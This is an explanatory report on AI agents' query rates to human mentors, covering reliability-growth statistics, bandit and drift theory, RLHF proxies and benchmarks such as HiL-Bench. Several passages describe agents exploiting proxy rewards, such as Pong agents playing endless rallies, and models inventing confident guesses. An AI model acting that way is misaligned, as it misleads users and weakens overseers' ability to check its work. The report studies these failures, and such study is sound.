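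A query rate that levels off above zero doesn't always indicate poor learning. If 2% of tasks leave out something that only the user knows, even a perfect learner has to keep asking about those tasks.

The T^(21/22) agent has the opposite problem. It is self-sufficient in the formal sense, but halving the query rate it has at a million steps takes a run 2^22 times as long, or over four trillion steps. It would not ask less often than the floor agent until about 10^37 steps. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm sets the rate of its random queries by the same formula and so asks at least this often, which means the slow decay isn't only a result of a loose proof. For a supervisor who wants few interruptions, the floor agent is the better choice in any feasible run, even though its queries grow linearly.

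### Chance variation in the counts

The table gives expected counts, but real counts vary. Suppose an agent makes 100 queries in 1,000 steps. At 10,000 steps, we would expect 1,000 queries if the exponent is 1 and 891 if it is 0.95. If queries arrive independently, the count of 100 has a standard error of about 10, so both predictions are uncertain by about 10%. The longer run's count has an error of about 3%, which brings the combined error to about 10.5%. The two predictions differ by about 11.5% on a logarithmic scale, or about one standard error. With one run at each horizon, that is far too little to distinguish linear growth from growth close to Plaut and colleagues' bound for ten numbers.

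Most of the error comes from the short run, so repeating that run is the way to reduce the error with the fewest extra steps. Ten runs of 1,000 steps and one of 10,000 use 20,000 steps and separate the two exponents by about two and a half standard errors. One run of 1,000 steps and one of 100,000 separate them by slightly less and use about five times as many steps.

These figures are optimistic, because queries tend to come in bursts when an agent reaches an unfamiliar part of a task. If the variance of the count is four times its mean, every standard error doubles, so an evaluator should measure the spread from repeated runs instead of assuming it. Even unlimited runs at 1,000 and 10,000 steps would not remove the effect of the floor, and the floor agent's estimated exponent would still be 0.53.

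### What reliability engineers do with a falling failure rate

Engineers who test a new machine face a similar problem. Failures become rarer as they fix the causes, and they have to judge from a limited test whether the machine is improving and how good it is now. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) traces their usual method to a 1964 study by Duane of complex aircraft accessories, in which the logarithm of total failures rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of test time. Crow later turned this pattern into a statistical model at the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity, called the power-law or *Crow-AMSAA* model. The US Department of Defense's handbook for weapons development, *Reliability Growth Management* (2011), is a standard reference.

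In this model, the expected number of failures by time t is λ·t^β, where λ sets the scale, and the failure rate at time t is λ·β·t^(β−1). When β is below 1, the failure rate falls, which engineers count as improvement. When β equals 1, the rate is constant, and when β is above 1, the rate rises and the machine is getting worse. If we replace failures with queries and hours with steps, β is the growth exponent within a single run.

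To estimate β, engineers use the times at which failures occurred. If F failures occur at times X₁, …, X_F in a test of length T, the handbook's estimate is

β̂ = F / Σ ln(T / Xᵢ).

When events spread evenly over the test, ln(T/X) averages about 1, so β̂ is close to 1. Early events have large values of ln(T/X), which pull β̂ down. The two agents from the start of the report each made 100 queries in 1,000 steps. If their queries fall evenly within each block of 200 steps, β̂ is about 0.51 for the front-loaded agent and 1 for the steady one. *Power law (Duane) model*, a handbook page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommends a version of this formula over fitting a line to the logarithmic plot. That version has F − 1 in the numerator, which removes a bias.

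Ten events can be enough to show that a rate has fallen. The usual trend test assumes a constant rate. For F events at times Xᵢ in a test of length T, 2·Σ ln(T/Xᵢ) would then follow a chi-squared distribution with 2F degrees of freedom, whose mean is 2F. A value far above the mean is evidence that events became rarer. In a NIST example, a 1,500-hour test had failures at 5, 40, 43, 175, 389, 712, 747, 795, 1,299 and 1,478 hours. The statistic is 37.2 against a mean of 20, and a constant rate would produce a value that high only about 1% of the time.

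Ten failures are not enough to show how fast the rate is falling. ReliaWiki's *Crow-AMSAA Confidence Bounds*, a reference page for users of reliability software, gives two methods for calculating a confidence interval for β. Crow's method, which again uses the chi-squared distribution, gives a 95% interval of about 0.26 to 0.92 for NIST's ten failures. If these were queries and the agent continued for a hundred times as long, the lower figure would imply about 33 queries in total and the upper one about 690. The current rate is also uncertain. NIST estimates an average of 310 hours between failures at the end of the test, with an 80% interval of 158 to 549 hours.

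More events narrow the interval slowly, because the standard error of β̂ is roughly β̂ divided by √F. With 100 queries and an estimate of 1, the 95% interval is about 0.81 to 1.21. Telling 0.95 from 1 within one run takes around 1,500 queries. An evaluator with few queries per run can pool the runs. Lindqvist's lecture slides *TMA4275 Lifetime Analysis* (2014) add up the test statistics of several machines. The pooled test lets each machine have its own constant rate, which suits agents on tasks of different difficulty. In his example, six failures on three machines give a pooled statistic of 8.89 on 12 degrees of freedom, with a p-value of 0.58, which shows no sign of a trend. According to *What is a trend test?*, a help page for Minitab's statistical software, such a result means only that there isn't enough evidence to reject a constant rate, so the power law may still be the right model.

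### Where the analogy with failures breaks down

These methods can mislead badly, as the floor agent shows. In a run of 10,000 steps, its 256 queries would give a β̂ of about 0.57, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.50 to 0.64. The trend test would overwhelmingly reject a constant rate, and correctly, because the rate did fall. But the interval for β is valid only if the power law holds, and here it doesn't. Under the fitted model, the query rate would be about 1.5% at the end of the run and keep falling towards zero, whereas the true rate is 2% and stays there.

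The handbook provides a check for this, the Cramér–von Mises test, which compares the share of events that had occurred by each time with the share the fitted curve implies. It rejects the model when the sum of the squared differences is too large. With 256 queries, the test would probably reject the power law for the floor agent. The evaluator would then know that the extrapolation is unsafe, but not whether the true curve has a floor or a sublinear shape other than a power law.

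Floors of this kind seem to be common in real machines. *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, by Jones at NASA, reanalyzes 14 sets of failure data, most from military handbooks. Jones argues that a short burst of early failures followed by a constant rate describes 9 of the 14 better than an endless decline does. Four of the other five show no improvement. In the ten sets that do improve, the final cumulative failure rate is between 2.4% and 53% of the initial one, and 17% on average. The floor agent's query rate falls from 30% to 2%, or to about 7% of its initial value, which would fit within that range.

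Jones's analysis has weaknesses. In his main example, a set of 56 failures that Crow used, the initial rate is based on a single early failure. He also takes the last cumulative rate in each set as its floor, and small changes in that value change his fitted exponents a great deal. Early data can show that a floor is likely and still give a badly wrong estimate of its height. From the first five failures in Crow's data, Jones's procedure puts the floor at about 0.197 failures per unit of time, but by the fiftieth failure the cumulative rate had fallen to 0.135.

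Other assumptions of the model also don't fully fit agents. The model treats the numbers of events in separate stretches of time as independent, but an agent that learns from an answer is less likely to ask the next similar question. The model's rate also has no upper limit near the start of a test. With 100 queries in 1,000 steps and β = 0.5, the expected number of queries on the first step is about three, but the agent can make at most one. The Department of Defense describes a discrete version for tests with separate trials, which is closer to an agent's situation. The department also restricts the continuous model to a single phase of testing and warns that the model won't fit if reliability jumps. An update to an agent's underlying language model is such a jump, so an evaluator should start a new fit after each update.

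The National Research Council objects that most reliability growth models assume only the fixes change between tests. If engineers test a system in the cold, repair what breaks, and then test it in the heat, reliability may drop even though the design has improved. An agent's query rate could likewise rise or fall with the mix of tasks. The council concludes that analysts should check that the models' assumptions are plausible before using them.

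The most important difference between machine failures and agent queries is that an agent decides whether to ask. Fewer failures under the same conditions mean the machine has improved, but a β below 1 shows only that the agent asks less often over time, which it could do without improving.

### Do current benchmarks run long enough?

*EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou, Qin and colleagues, 2026), from ByteDance's Seed group, has some of the longest runs of any agent benchmark. It tested language-model agents on 134 tasks in science, software engineering, optimisation, office work, formal mathematics and games. The team ran agents for 12 hours on each task, and extended runs to 28 hours for 80 of the tasks and to 72 hours for 18. They report that runs in another recent benchmark, *Agents' Last Exam*, average roughly one hour.

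The agent gets two kinds of feedback. It can run tests and simulations in its own workspace as often as it likes, and it can submit its work to a separate judge, which checks it against hidden cases or criteria and returns a score, a verdict or a diagnosis. The system can limit the number of submissions and require a wait between them. It also scores the agent's work at fixed intervals without showing the agent the results, so researchers can follow its progress without helping it.

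*EdgeBench* shows that agents learn during such runs, which is a precondition for a meaningful decline in queries. On 17 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 on average after 12 continuous hours. Its best attempt out of six separate two-hour attempts, with no memory between them, averaged 36.1.

But the benchmark doesn't measure oracle queries or their decline. The closest thing to a query is a submission, which the agent initiates to receive a hidden evaluation of work it has already done. However, an extra submission can never lower the agent's score, because submissions carry no penalty and the score at any time is the best so far. Zhu and colleagues report how many submissions each model made and what share improved its best score, but not whether submissions became rarer.

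One case study suggests what a query curve from this data might look like. An agent that had to reconstruct a gravitational-wave signal made 224 submissions in 12 hours, and only 27 of them raised its best score by at least 0.1 percentage points. It made 17 submissions in the fifth hour, close to its average of about 19 an hour. An agent with no reason to economise would be expected to keep a steady rate like this, though a single hour is weak evidence. The agent also had to wait 120 seconds between submissions, which capped the total at 360 and would have limited any early burst.

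If the submissions were queries with a price, made at 19 an hour, then one 12-hour run and one 72-hour run on the same task would separate exponents of 0.95 and 1 by only about 1.2 standard errors. Pooling 18 tasks would raise that to about five standard errors, if the exponent were the same on all of them and the queries were independent. There could therefore be enough data. The range of horizons is a bigger problem, because 12 to 72 hours is only a factor of six, and the floor agent's query growth looked strongly sublinear over a factor of ten.

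Zhu and colleagues' results show that a formula can fit the data well without establishing what happens in the long run. They fitted the average score over time with four S-shaped formulas that approach their ceilings in different ways. The typical errors were between 0.390 and 0.404 points on a 100-point scale, so the data hardly distinguish between the formulas. Their preferred formula, fitted to the first 6.5 hours, predicted the averages up to 12 hours to within about one point, but that is less than a doubling of the time. Individual tasks were much more erratic than the averages, with long plateaus and sudden jumps. A query rate averaged over many tasks could be as smooth as their average scores, and a formula that falls to zero could fit it about as well as one that levels off at 2%.

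## Should an agent ask early or keep asking?

An agent should ask early when later situations resemble earlier ones and the right answers stay the same. If either condition fails, it needs to save some queries for later. Later situations can differ from earlier ones even in a task whose rules never change, because the agent's behavior changes as it learns and leads it into situations it hasn't met before.

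### The case for asking early

In an unchanging task, an answer can improve every later decision, so it is worth more at the start of a run than near the end. Suppose asking a question reduces the agent's total reward by 2, and the answer adds 0.01 on each later step. At the start of a 1,000-step run, the answer adds about 10. In the last 200 steps, it adds less than the 2 lost by asking. Each additional answer also tends to add less than the one before, so in practice the agent should stop asking well before step 800.

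For bandits, Krueger and colleagues argue that the best strategy is to query on every round up to some point and then never again. An agent that declines to query in one round enters the next with the same information and one fewer round in which to use it, so if a query wasn't worth making before, it isn't worth making now.

That point comes later in longer runs, but not in proportion. Krueger and colleagues show that the problem belongs to a class in which the worst-case regret over n rounds grows as n^(2/3), compared with n^(1/2) for an ordinary bandit, where the agent sees every reward for free. A rough calculation explains the exponent. After N queries, the agent can distinguish arms whose averages differ by about 1/√N. In the worst case it commits to an arm that is worse by about that much, and loses n/√N over the run. The queries cost c·N. The sum of the two is smallest when

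N = (n / 2c)^(2/3).

With c = 2, the agent should make about 184 queries in 10,000 rounds and about 3,970 in a million. Its query count grows sublinearly, like that of Plaut and colleagues' algorithm, but the agent makes all its queries at the start, while their algorithm spreads them evenly over the run.

### What goes wrong when an agent stops too soon

An agent in a bandit problem has to decide when to stop querying without knowing the arms' true averages. The obvious method, estimating what one more answer would change, makes the agent stop too early. Suppose the agent has seen ten rewards from each of two arms, with seven successes from the first and five from the second. One more success would raise the second arm's average from 0.5 to 0.55, and one more failure would lower the first arm's from 0.7 to 0.64. The first arm would stay ahead in either case, so the next query appears worthless,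 even though twenty more answers might show that the second arm is better.

Krueger and colleagues propose a rule that looks further ahead, the *mind-changing cost heuristic*. The agent estimates m, the number of successive queries it would take for the second-best arm to catch up. It also estimates R, the regret it should expect if it committed to its current favourite for the rest of the run. It queries only while

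c·m < α·R,

where α is a constant that the designers tune. In the example, their formula gives m = 10. If c = 2, α = 1 and the agent expects to lose 0.01 per round by committing now, it keeps asking as long as more than 2,000 rounds remain.

They compared this rule with three others over 10,000 rounds, at query prices of 2 and 50. One of the others queries with probability 1/t in round t. Its query rate falls smoothly towards zero, but it makes only about ten queries per run on average, however hard the arms are to tell apart. Another stops querying when a standard bandit algorithm has narrowed its choice to one arm. Both ignore the price of a query, which is why they sometimes performed poorly. The mind-changing rule never quite beat the best of the other rules, but it handled the change in price better. In a separate test with six arms, it did slightly better than a stopping time fixed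 in advance and was much less sensitive to tuning.

Schulze and Evans tested BAMCP, an algorithm that plans by simulating possible futures, on two arms that give a reward 20% and 80% of the time. Each query subtracted 0.5 from the agent's return. An ideal planner would query on the first few steps of a 30-step or 50-step run, but BAMCP almost never queried in 30 steps and seldom did in 50. Its returns were closer to those of random choice than to those of the best policy.

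The cause was circular. BAMCP's simulated agent didn't use what a simulated query revealed, so queries seemed only to reduce reward, and the real agent avoided them. But the simulated agent learned only from answers to the real agent's queries, so it never improved. Schulze and Evans fixed this by letting the simulated agent learn during each simulation. In runs longer than 15 steps, the new version, BAMCP++, mostly came close to the return of an agent that always picks the better arm, minus the penalty for three queries.

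### When the useful questions come later

The argument for stopping queries in bandits assumes that an agent learns nothing between them. In a task with many states, it can learn where its actions lead without querying. Krueger and colleagues point out that the best agent sometimes explores the environment before it asks about any rewards, so that it can choose its questions better. In that case, its query rate rises before it falls.

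Krueger and colleagues tested several rules over 4,096 episodes in small environments. In a ten-state corridor much like the maze with the late fork, rules that estimated the value of each reward separately did best because they avoided queries about states that the agent can't avoid. In a simple chain of ten states, the same rules led the agent to query more than the answers were worth, and rules that used simulation to set the same number of queries for every state did better. With the higher penalty per query, an agent that never queried also did remarkably well in the chain. They caution that these experiments are not a rigorous evaluation.

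Under a simple rule that Schulze and Evans call *First-N*, an agent asks early without using up its questions at the start. It queries the first N times it tries each action in each state, so it starts asking again if it enters a new part of the environment late in a run. On 25 random environments, First-N earned an average return of 55.7, against 60.2 for BAMCP++, which chooses its questions more carefully. On four mazes with 50 episodes each, First-N did better on all four, earning 42.9 against 32.9 on the largest. Its indiscriminate early questions had more time to improve its return, while BAMCP++ had to plan over a longer horizon with the same number of simulations. First-N also benefited from rewards that were about equally variable everywhere, because no single N suits all rewards when some are much noisier than others.

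The agents in these experiments differ in more than when they ask. Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Which Rewards Matter?*, made a closer comparison by holding the number of labels fixed. They started from recorded behaviour without rewards, chose which states to label, and trained a policy on the result. One strategy picks states by how often they occur in the recorded data. Another labels one state at a time, retrains the policy, and picks the next state from those the new policy visits.

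In a grid with a cliff to avoid, where 30% of states were labelled, using the agent's changing policy to choose which states to label gave an average return of −93, compared with −463 using the recorded data. In a branching environment, the recorded data worked better with 10% of states labelled (6.1 against 4.7), and the changing policy worked better with 50% (16.4 against 15.4). While an agent still knows little, its current behaviour can be a poor basis for choosing what to ask about.

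Both strategies failed in an environment of two connected rooms. With 30% of states labelled, each earned a return of 0.1, while picking states at random earned 0.5. The useful states include a bottleneck between the rooms, which the policies rarely visited. Chaudhari and colleagues also searched for the best sets of labels, and even the smallest included states with penalties, such as traps. Asking about hazards this early is safer with a mentor than with an oracle that returns rewards.

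### How optimising a proxy creates new questions

A proxy reward can be accurate for the behaviour people have labelled but wrong about behaviour that appears later. Because the agent is trained to score well on the proxy, it tends towards behaviour that the proxy scores too highly. Early labels can't correct these errors if the agent hasn't yet produced the behaviour that reveals them.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues tested this directly in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Their agents learned Atari games and simulated robot movements without seeing the tasks' own rewards. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the better clip in each pair. A model learned to predict these choices and supplied the reward for training. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

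In one variant, Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, and the agents performed poorly. As an agent improved, it encountered situations that the early clips didn't show, and the proxy captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, for instance, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. Collecting comparisons throughout training prevented agents from exploiting the proxy this way.

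Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, studied the same problem in language models, where expert judgments are scarce. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write short stories, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments for AI alignment research proposals. Larger Claude models stood in for the human expert. The expert wrote a critique of each piece of work and scored it out of 100. A copy of the smaller model served as the proxy and graded the work during training.

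They first trained each model directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 expert samples. This raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They then measured what share of that gain each method that used fewer expert samples recovered.

| Proxy | Short stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 8% | 39% |
| Updated through its instructions | Up to 35%, with about 1/50 of the expert samples | About 35%, with about 1/30 |
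| Fine-tuned, largest batches | 100%, with about 1/3 | 100% |
| Fine-tuned, smallest batches | About 80%, with as little as 1/20 | 100%, with about 1/10 |

In the second row, Ye and Benton improved the proxy by rewriting its grading instructions. For both tasks, the most successful version used a rubric that a strong model wrote from ten graded examples. They generated 10 or 20 candidate sets of instructions at a time, compared each candidate's grades with the expert's, and combined the best three. After every 50 training steps, they collected about 100 new expert grades and revised the instructions if the model's true performance had fallen by more than one standard deviation.

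Most of the expert samples were used to choose between proxies and to check for over-optimisation, when the proxy's scores keep rising while the expert's scores fall. Writing a rubric took ten examples, but comparing the candidates took 800 or more. The checks were necessary because over-optimisation began at very different points in different runs. They served much the same purpose as audit queries, which an agent makes on randomly chosen steps whatever its confidence. A designer who plans only for the answers that a proxy learns from could greatly underestimate how many expert answers are needed.

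Continuing to query is useful only if the learner can learn from the answers. Revising the rubrics barely improved performance after the first revision for stories or the first round for plans, and for plans the rubrics did no better than a proxy with its original instructions. Ye and Benton also found that asking the expert about the samples on which the proxy was least consistent, or on which it disagreed most with the expert, improved the proxy no more than picking samples at random.

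The proxy learned from them much better through fine-tuning, which changes its internal weights. For stories, Ye and Benton's smallest batches were 3,000 expert samples at the start and another 1,500 after every 500 steps, and their largest were 20,000 at the start and another 10,000 after every 800 steps. The content of the answers also mattered, since an agent that learns less from each answer has to ask more often. When the proxy learned from the expert's scores without the critiques, over-optimisation appeared within 200 steps of every update, even with as many samples as in the largest batches.

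To find out whether the later samples mattered, Ye and Benton restarted story training from the original model with each version of the fine-tuned proxy. Training recovered the full gain with the second and third versions, but not with the first, which had seen only the original model's stories. All the versions agreed with the expert about equally well on early stories, and differences appeared only after several hundred training steps. This supports continued querying, but the later versions had also learned from more samples. A fairer test would have given the first version the same number of samples, all from the original model.

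The study is also limited because it ran each method only once or twice and used a language model in place of a human expert. In both this study and that of Christiano and colleagues, the training procedure decided when to ask, so neither shows that an agent could have recognised the need for new answers itself.

### Why drift keeps the query rate above zero

The right answers may change, for example when a user's preferences shift or a company revises its rules. In *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept*, Hanneke, Kanade and Yang (2015) analyse a learner that sees a random situation on each step, guesses its label, and may then ask for the answer. The rule that determines the labels can change a little on every step, and the drift rate, Δ, is an upper limit on the probability that the old and new rules disagree about a random situation.

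Under steady drift, the learner can't stop making mistakes even if it asks every time. Hanneke and colleagues prove this for rules that divide a circle in half with a line through its centre, where a learner can guarantee a sublinear number of mistakes if and only if the total drift is sublinear. A mentor who answers before the agent acts would prevent mistakes on the steps where the agent asks, but not on the others.

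For rules that divide a sphere in d dimensions in the same way, they give an algorithm whose mistake rate and query rate are both of order √(dΔ), ignoring logarithmic factors. With d = 10 and a drift Δ of one in a million per step, √(dΔ) is about 0.3%. The logarithmic factor raises the bound on the query rate to about 12%, with constants set to 1. Neither rate falls as the run gets longer, so the bound on total queries grows linearly with the length of the run.

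Their version for general classes of rules works in batches of about √(d/Δ) steps. At the start of each batch, the learner treats every rule in the class as possible. It asks whenever the remaining rules disagree about the current situation, and discards rules that make too many mistakes. Its query rate typically falls during the batch and jumps when the next one begins. An evaluator who watched only one batch could easily mistake the fall for lasting decay.

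Hanneke and colleagues prove that this many queries are enough, but not that a learner needs them all. An example shows why the rate can't go to zero. Suppose a driver brakes when the distance falls below a cutoff, and the cutoff moves by 0.0001 per step on a scale from 0 to 1 where all distances are equally likely. Suppose also that ten queries can locate the cutoff almost exactly, and that we can ignore the steps this takes.

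If the agent locates the cutoff once and never asks again, and the cutoff keeps moving the same way, the agent acts wrongly on 10% of steps after 1,000 steps and on half of them after 5,000. If it makes ten new queries every m steps, its query rate is 10/m and its average error rate is 0.0001·m/2. When an error is as bad as a query, the best choice is m ≈ 447, where both rates are about 2.2%. With this strategy, the agent can't lower the combined rate any further, however long it runs.

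The best query rate in this example is proportional to the square root of the drift, as in Hanneke and colleagues' bound. If the drift were a quarter as fast, the agent could ask half as often. If the drift died away over time, the query rate could fall towards zero. A slow decline in queries may therefore be due more to the task becoming stable than to the agent improving.

Sudden changes are easier to handle than steady drift, provided the agent is still asking. Hanneke and colleagues' algorithm for the sphere starts over in every batch, so a complete change of rule adds only about √(d/Δ) mistakes, roughly one batch's worth. An agent that had made all its queries early would have no answers about the new rule to learn from.

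### Spacing queries when anything may change

If an agent has a fixed number of queries and no idea how the task will change, spreading them evenly is a sound choice. In *Agnostic Continuous-Time Online Learning*, Devulapalli, Wu and colleagues study a learner that may make S queries during a period of length T. It divides the period into S equal blocks and makes one query at a random moment in each. Because the moment is random, the learner's error on that query is an unbiased estimate of its error over the whole block.

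Regret here compares the learner with the best single rule it could have used throughout. For a class with Littlestone dimension L, the regret over T rounds with S queries is of order T·√(L/S), up to a logarithmic factor. Devulapalli and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor. With L = 1 and constants set to 1, 100 queries limit the average regret to about 10%, and 10,000 limit it to about 1%. The average regret can approach zero even if the number of queries grows more slowly than T. This doesn't contradict the result on drift, because under steady drift the best single rule also makes many mistakes.

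Spacing queries evenly fails if the environment reacts to them. A restaurant that knows an inspector comes once a month, on a random day, can keep its kitchen clean until the visit and then relax for the rest of the month. Devulapalli and colleagues construct such an environment, in which the learner sees only easy cases when it asks and meets the hard ones afterwards. Its regret is at least T/4, however many queries it makes. They solve this by drawing the time of each query at random from a window that opens as soon as the previous query ends, so a query can come at any time. They also give less weight to answers that come late in a window, which keeps the estimates unbiased. The expected regret is then of the same order as before.

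### What a decay score would penalise

Asking most questions early suits tasks where the same situations recur and the answers stay fixed. A task with distinct stages calls for a new burst of queries at each stage, and a task that keeps changing calls for queries throughout. A score that rewards only a falling query rate penalizes both of these patterns. Even when asking early is right, such a score gives too much credit for stopping early.

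The effect shows up in β̂, the growth exponent that reliability engineers estimate from event times in a single run. A lower β̂ means a steeper decline. Each row below covers a run of 10,000 steps and compares an agent that asks sensibly with one that asks too little.

| Task | Sensible agent | β̂ | Agent that asks too little | β̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanging bandit | Queries on the first 184 steps, then stops | 0.20 | Stops after 10 queries | 0.13 |
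| New stage begins halfway | Queries on 20% of the first 500 steps of each stage and 1% of the rest | 0.54 | Ignores the new stage and stays at 1% | 0.41 |
| Steadily drifting cutoff | Makes 10 queries every 447 steps | 0.83 | Stops after the first 10 queries | 0.13 |

The agent that asks too little gets the better score in every row. The gap is widest under drift, where stopping does the most harm. An evaluator could avoid some of these mistakes by comparing agents only on the same task and using the score only for tasks whose situations and answers stay fixed. But the first row meets both conditions, and the agent that stopped asking before it had learned which arm was best still gets the better score.

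## Does a falling query rate show competence or overconfidence?

A falling query rate can show competence or overconfidence, and you can't tell which from the rate alone. An agent asks when it judges that it may be wrong, so its query rate depends on how often it would be wrong, how well it judges this, how much doubt it tolerates before asking, and how hard its tasks are. A change in any of these can lower the rate.

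### A query as a crossed threshold

Suppose that at each step the agent estimates the probability u that the action it is about to take is wrong, and queries a mentor when u is above a threshold τ. If the mentor is always right, the query avoids an expected loss of u·e, where e is the cost of an error. The answer may also improve later decisions, which is worth some amount v. Asking pays when u·e + v is greater than the price of the query, c, so the best threshold is

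τ = (c − v) / e.

If c = 1, e = 10 and v = 0, the agent should ask whenever it estimates more than a 10% chance of error. Early in a run, when answers are worth most, v might be 0.8, which would lower the best threshold to 2%.

The query rate is the share of steps on which u is above τ. It can fall in four ways:

1. The agent makes fewer errors, and its estimates fall with them.
2. The agent's estimates fall although its errors don't.
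3. The threshold rises, because queries become more expensive, errors matter less, little of the run remains, or someone changes the agent's instructions.
4. The tasks become easier, or repeat situations the agent has already asked about.

### Two agents with the same query curve

Suppose two agents each query on 30% of steps at first and on 5% later. The *improving agent's* error rate on unqueried steps drops from 4% to 1%, while the *stagnant agent's* rises from 4% to 10%. In the first 1,000 steps, each agent decides 700 alone and gets 28 wrong. In a later 1,000 steps, each decides 950 alone, and the improving agent makes 9.5 errors on average, compared with 95 for the stagnant agent.

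The stagnant agent could have the same abilities as before. It has stopped asking on 250 steps where it used to ask, and if its own action is wrong on about 27% of those steps, they add 67 errors to the original 28, for a total of 95.

We can compare the effects of competence and overconfidence from the same starting point. At first, 300 of every 1,000 steps are unfamiliar to the agent, and it asks about all of them. If it acted without asking, it would be wrong on 27% of the unfamiliar steps and 4% of the familiar ones.

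| Cause of the fall | Queries per 1,000 steps | Errors per 1,000 steps | Unqueried error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Starting point) | 300 | 28 | 4% |
| The agent learns | 50 | 9.5 | 1% |
| Confidence rises without learning | 50 | 95 | 10% |
| The threshold rises | 50 | 95 | 10% |
| Only 50 steps are now unfamiliar | 50 | 38 | 4% |

Rising confidence and a rising threshold lead to the same actions, so a record of queries and errors can't distinguish them. They differ in the agent's estimates: an overconfident agent might put its chance of error on the 250 steps at 3%, while an agent with a higher threshold still puts it at 27% and goes ahead.

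Going ahead without asking may even be right. Per 1,000 steps, the stagnant agent ends up making 250 fewer queries and 67 more errors than it did at the start, which is a net gain if an error counts as less than about 3.7 queries. If an error counts as ten queries, the combined total per 1,000 steps starts at 580 for both agents, then falls to 145 for the improving agent and rises to 1,000 for the stagnant one.

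In the last row, the unqueried error rate stays at 4% because the agent is as good as before on each kind of step. If the familiar steps also became easier, the error rate would fall too, and the record would look like learning. Repetition is harder to classify because an agent that has stored the answers to recurring questions does need less help, but only while the same questions recur.

A rise in the unqueried error rate doesn't prove overconfidence either. Suppose an agent with a 10% threshold learns enough to cut its chance of error on 250 unfamiliar steps from 27% to 8%, and correctly stops asking about them. Those steps are still riskier than the familiar ones, so its unqueried error rate rises from 4% to about 5%. Yet if it never asked about any step, it would have made about 108 errors per 1,000 steps before this learning and would make about 61 now.

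### Why training may favour guessing

A model can become more confident without learning anything if training rewards confidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that common grading methods do reward it. Most benchmarks for language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore scores p points on average, while "I don't know" always scores zero, so the best strategy is always to guess.

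Kalai and colleagues compare Model A, which signals when it is unsure and never invents an answer, with Model B, which is similar but always guesses. Suppose both can answer 70 of 100 questions without guessing, and a guess on the rest is right one time in five. Model B ranks higher, scoring 76 to Model A's 70, even though it makes 24 errors and Model A makes none.

Some false answers arise before anyone grades the model. If 20% of the birthdays in a model's training text appear there only once, Kalai and colleagues' analysis implies that the model will invent answers to at least 20% of questions about birthdays after its initial training. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know" instead, but grading doesn't reward that answer. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different dates in three attempts, all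 wrong.

Kalai and colleagues want to change how existing benchmarks are scored, because adding a few more tests of honesty would not outweigh the many benchmarks that reward guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. It also argues that training on human preferences rewards confident responses whether or not they are correct. However, Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which such training reduced some kinds of false answers.

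Under right-or-wrong grading, an agent that says "I don't know" scores nothing, but an agent that asks for help can use the answer and earn the point. If there is no penalty for queries, this grading rewards asking about everything. If each query loses c points, asking beats guessing whenever the chance of error is greater than c, as it should. The incentive to guess therefore comes mainly from tests where the agent can't ask for help. Training on such tests gives an agent plenty of practice at guessing but none at asking.

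An agent that asks fewer questions might still be able to detect its own uncertainty. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, meaning their confidence roughly matches how often they are right. Detecting uncertainty is harder in a long task, because the agent first has to recognize that there is a question.

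### How HiL-Bench tests the decision to ask

HiL-Bench tests whether agents notice *blockers*, which are gaps in a task that prevent a correct solution. Trinh and colleagues took 150 software tasks, which involve changing a large body of code, and 150 database tasks, which involve writing a query that answers a question. Annotators put three to five blockers into each task, for a total of 1,131. Of these, 42% are missing a necessary value, such as a request for "quick pit stops" that doesn't define "quick". Another 36% are ambiguous requests, and 22% are contradictions, such as a question about northern California schools that names southern ones.

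Each answer exists only in a hidden list, and the agent must not be able to guess or deduce it. Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if models solved it at most 5% of the time without help and at least one model solved it about 90% of the time when given all the missing information.

Most blockers become visible only as the agent works. When Claude Opus 4.6 had the text of the database tasks but no access to the databases, it found 11% of the blockers, compared with 61% when it could explore them. An agent that asked all its questions at the start would therefore miss most of the blockers.

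A separate language model simulates the human who answers the agent's questions. It compares each question with the hidden list and returns the answer if the question targets a blocker, or the words "irrelevant question" if it doesn't. One question can resolve only one blocker, and questions that are too broad count as irrelevant.

The main score, *Ask-F1*, combines two shares:

precision = relevant questions / all questions

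recall = blockers resolved / all blockers

Ask-F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, so it stays low if either is low. In Trinh and colleagues' example, an agent resolves four of five blockers by asking 50 questions, which gives it a recall of 80%, a precision of 8% and an Ask-F1 of 14.5%.

### What the models did

The fullest results, from May 2026, cover ten models, but Trinh and colleagues report question counts for only four of them. A task counts as solved if the agent succeeds in at least one of three attempts.

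| Model | Questions per task (software / database) | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 | Tasks solved (software / database) | Tasks solved overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | – | 53% | 53% | 53% | 32% / 27% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 36% | 50% | 42% | 15% / 39% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.7 / 4.5 | 40% | 49% | 44% | 9% / 39% | 24% |
| GLM-5.1 | – | 23% | 42% | 30% | 9% / 33% | 21% |
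| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.7 / 6.6 | 39% | 48% | 43% | 5% / 35% | 20% |
| Kimi K2.6 | – | 62% | 29% | 40% | 0% / 29% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.8 / 1.7 | 53% | 25% | 34% | 1% / 17% | 9% |
| Grok 4.20 | – | 19% | 28% | 23% | 7% / 9% | 8% |
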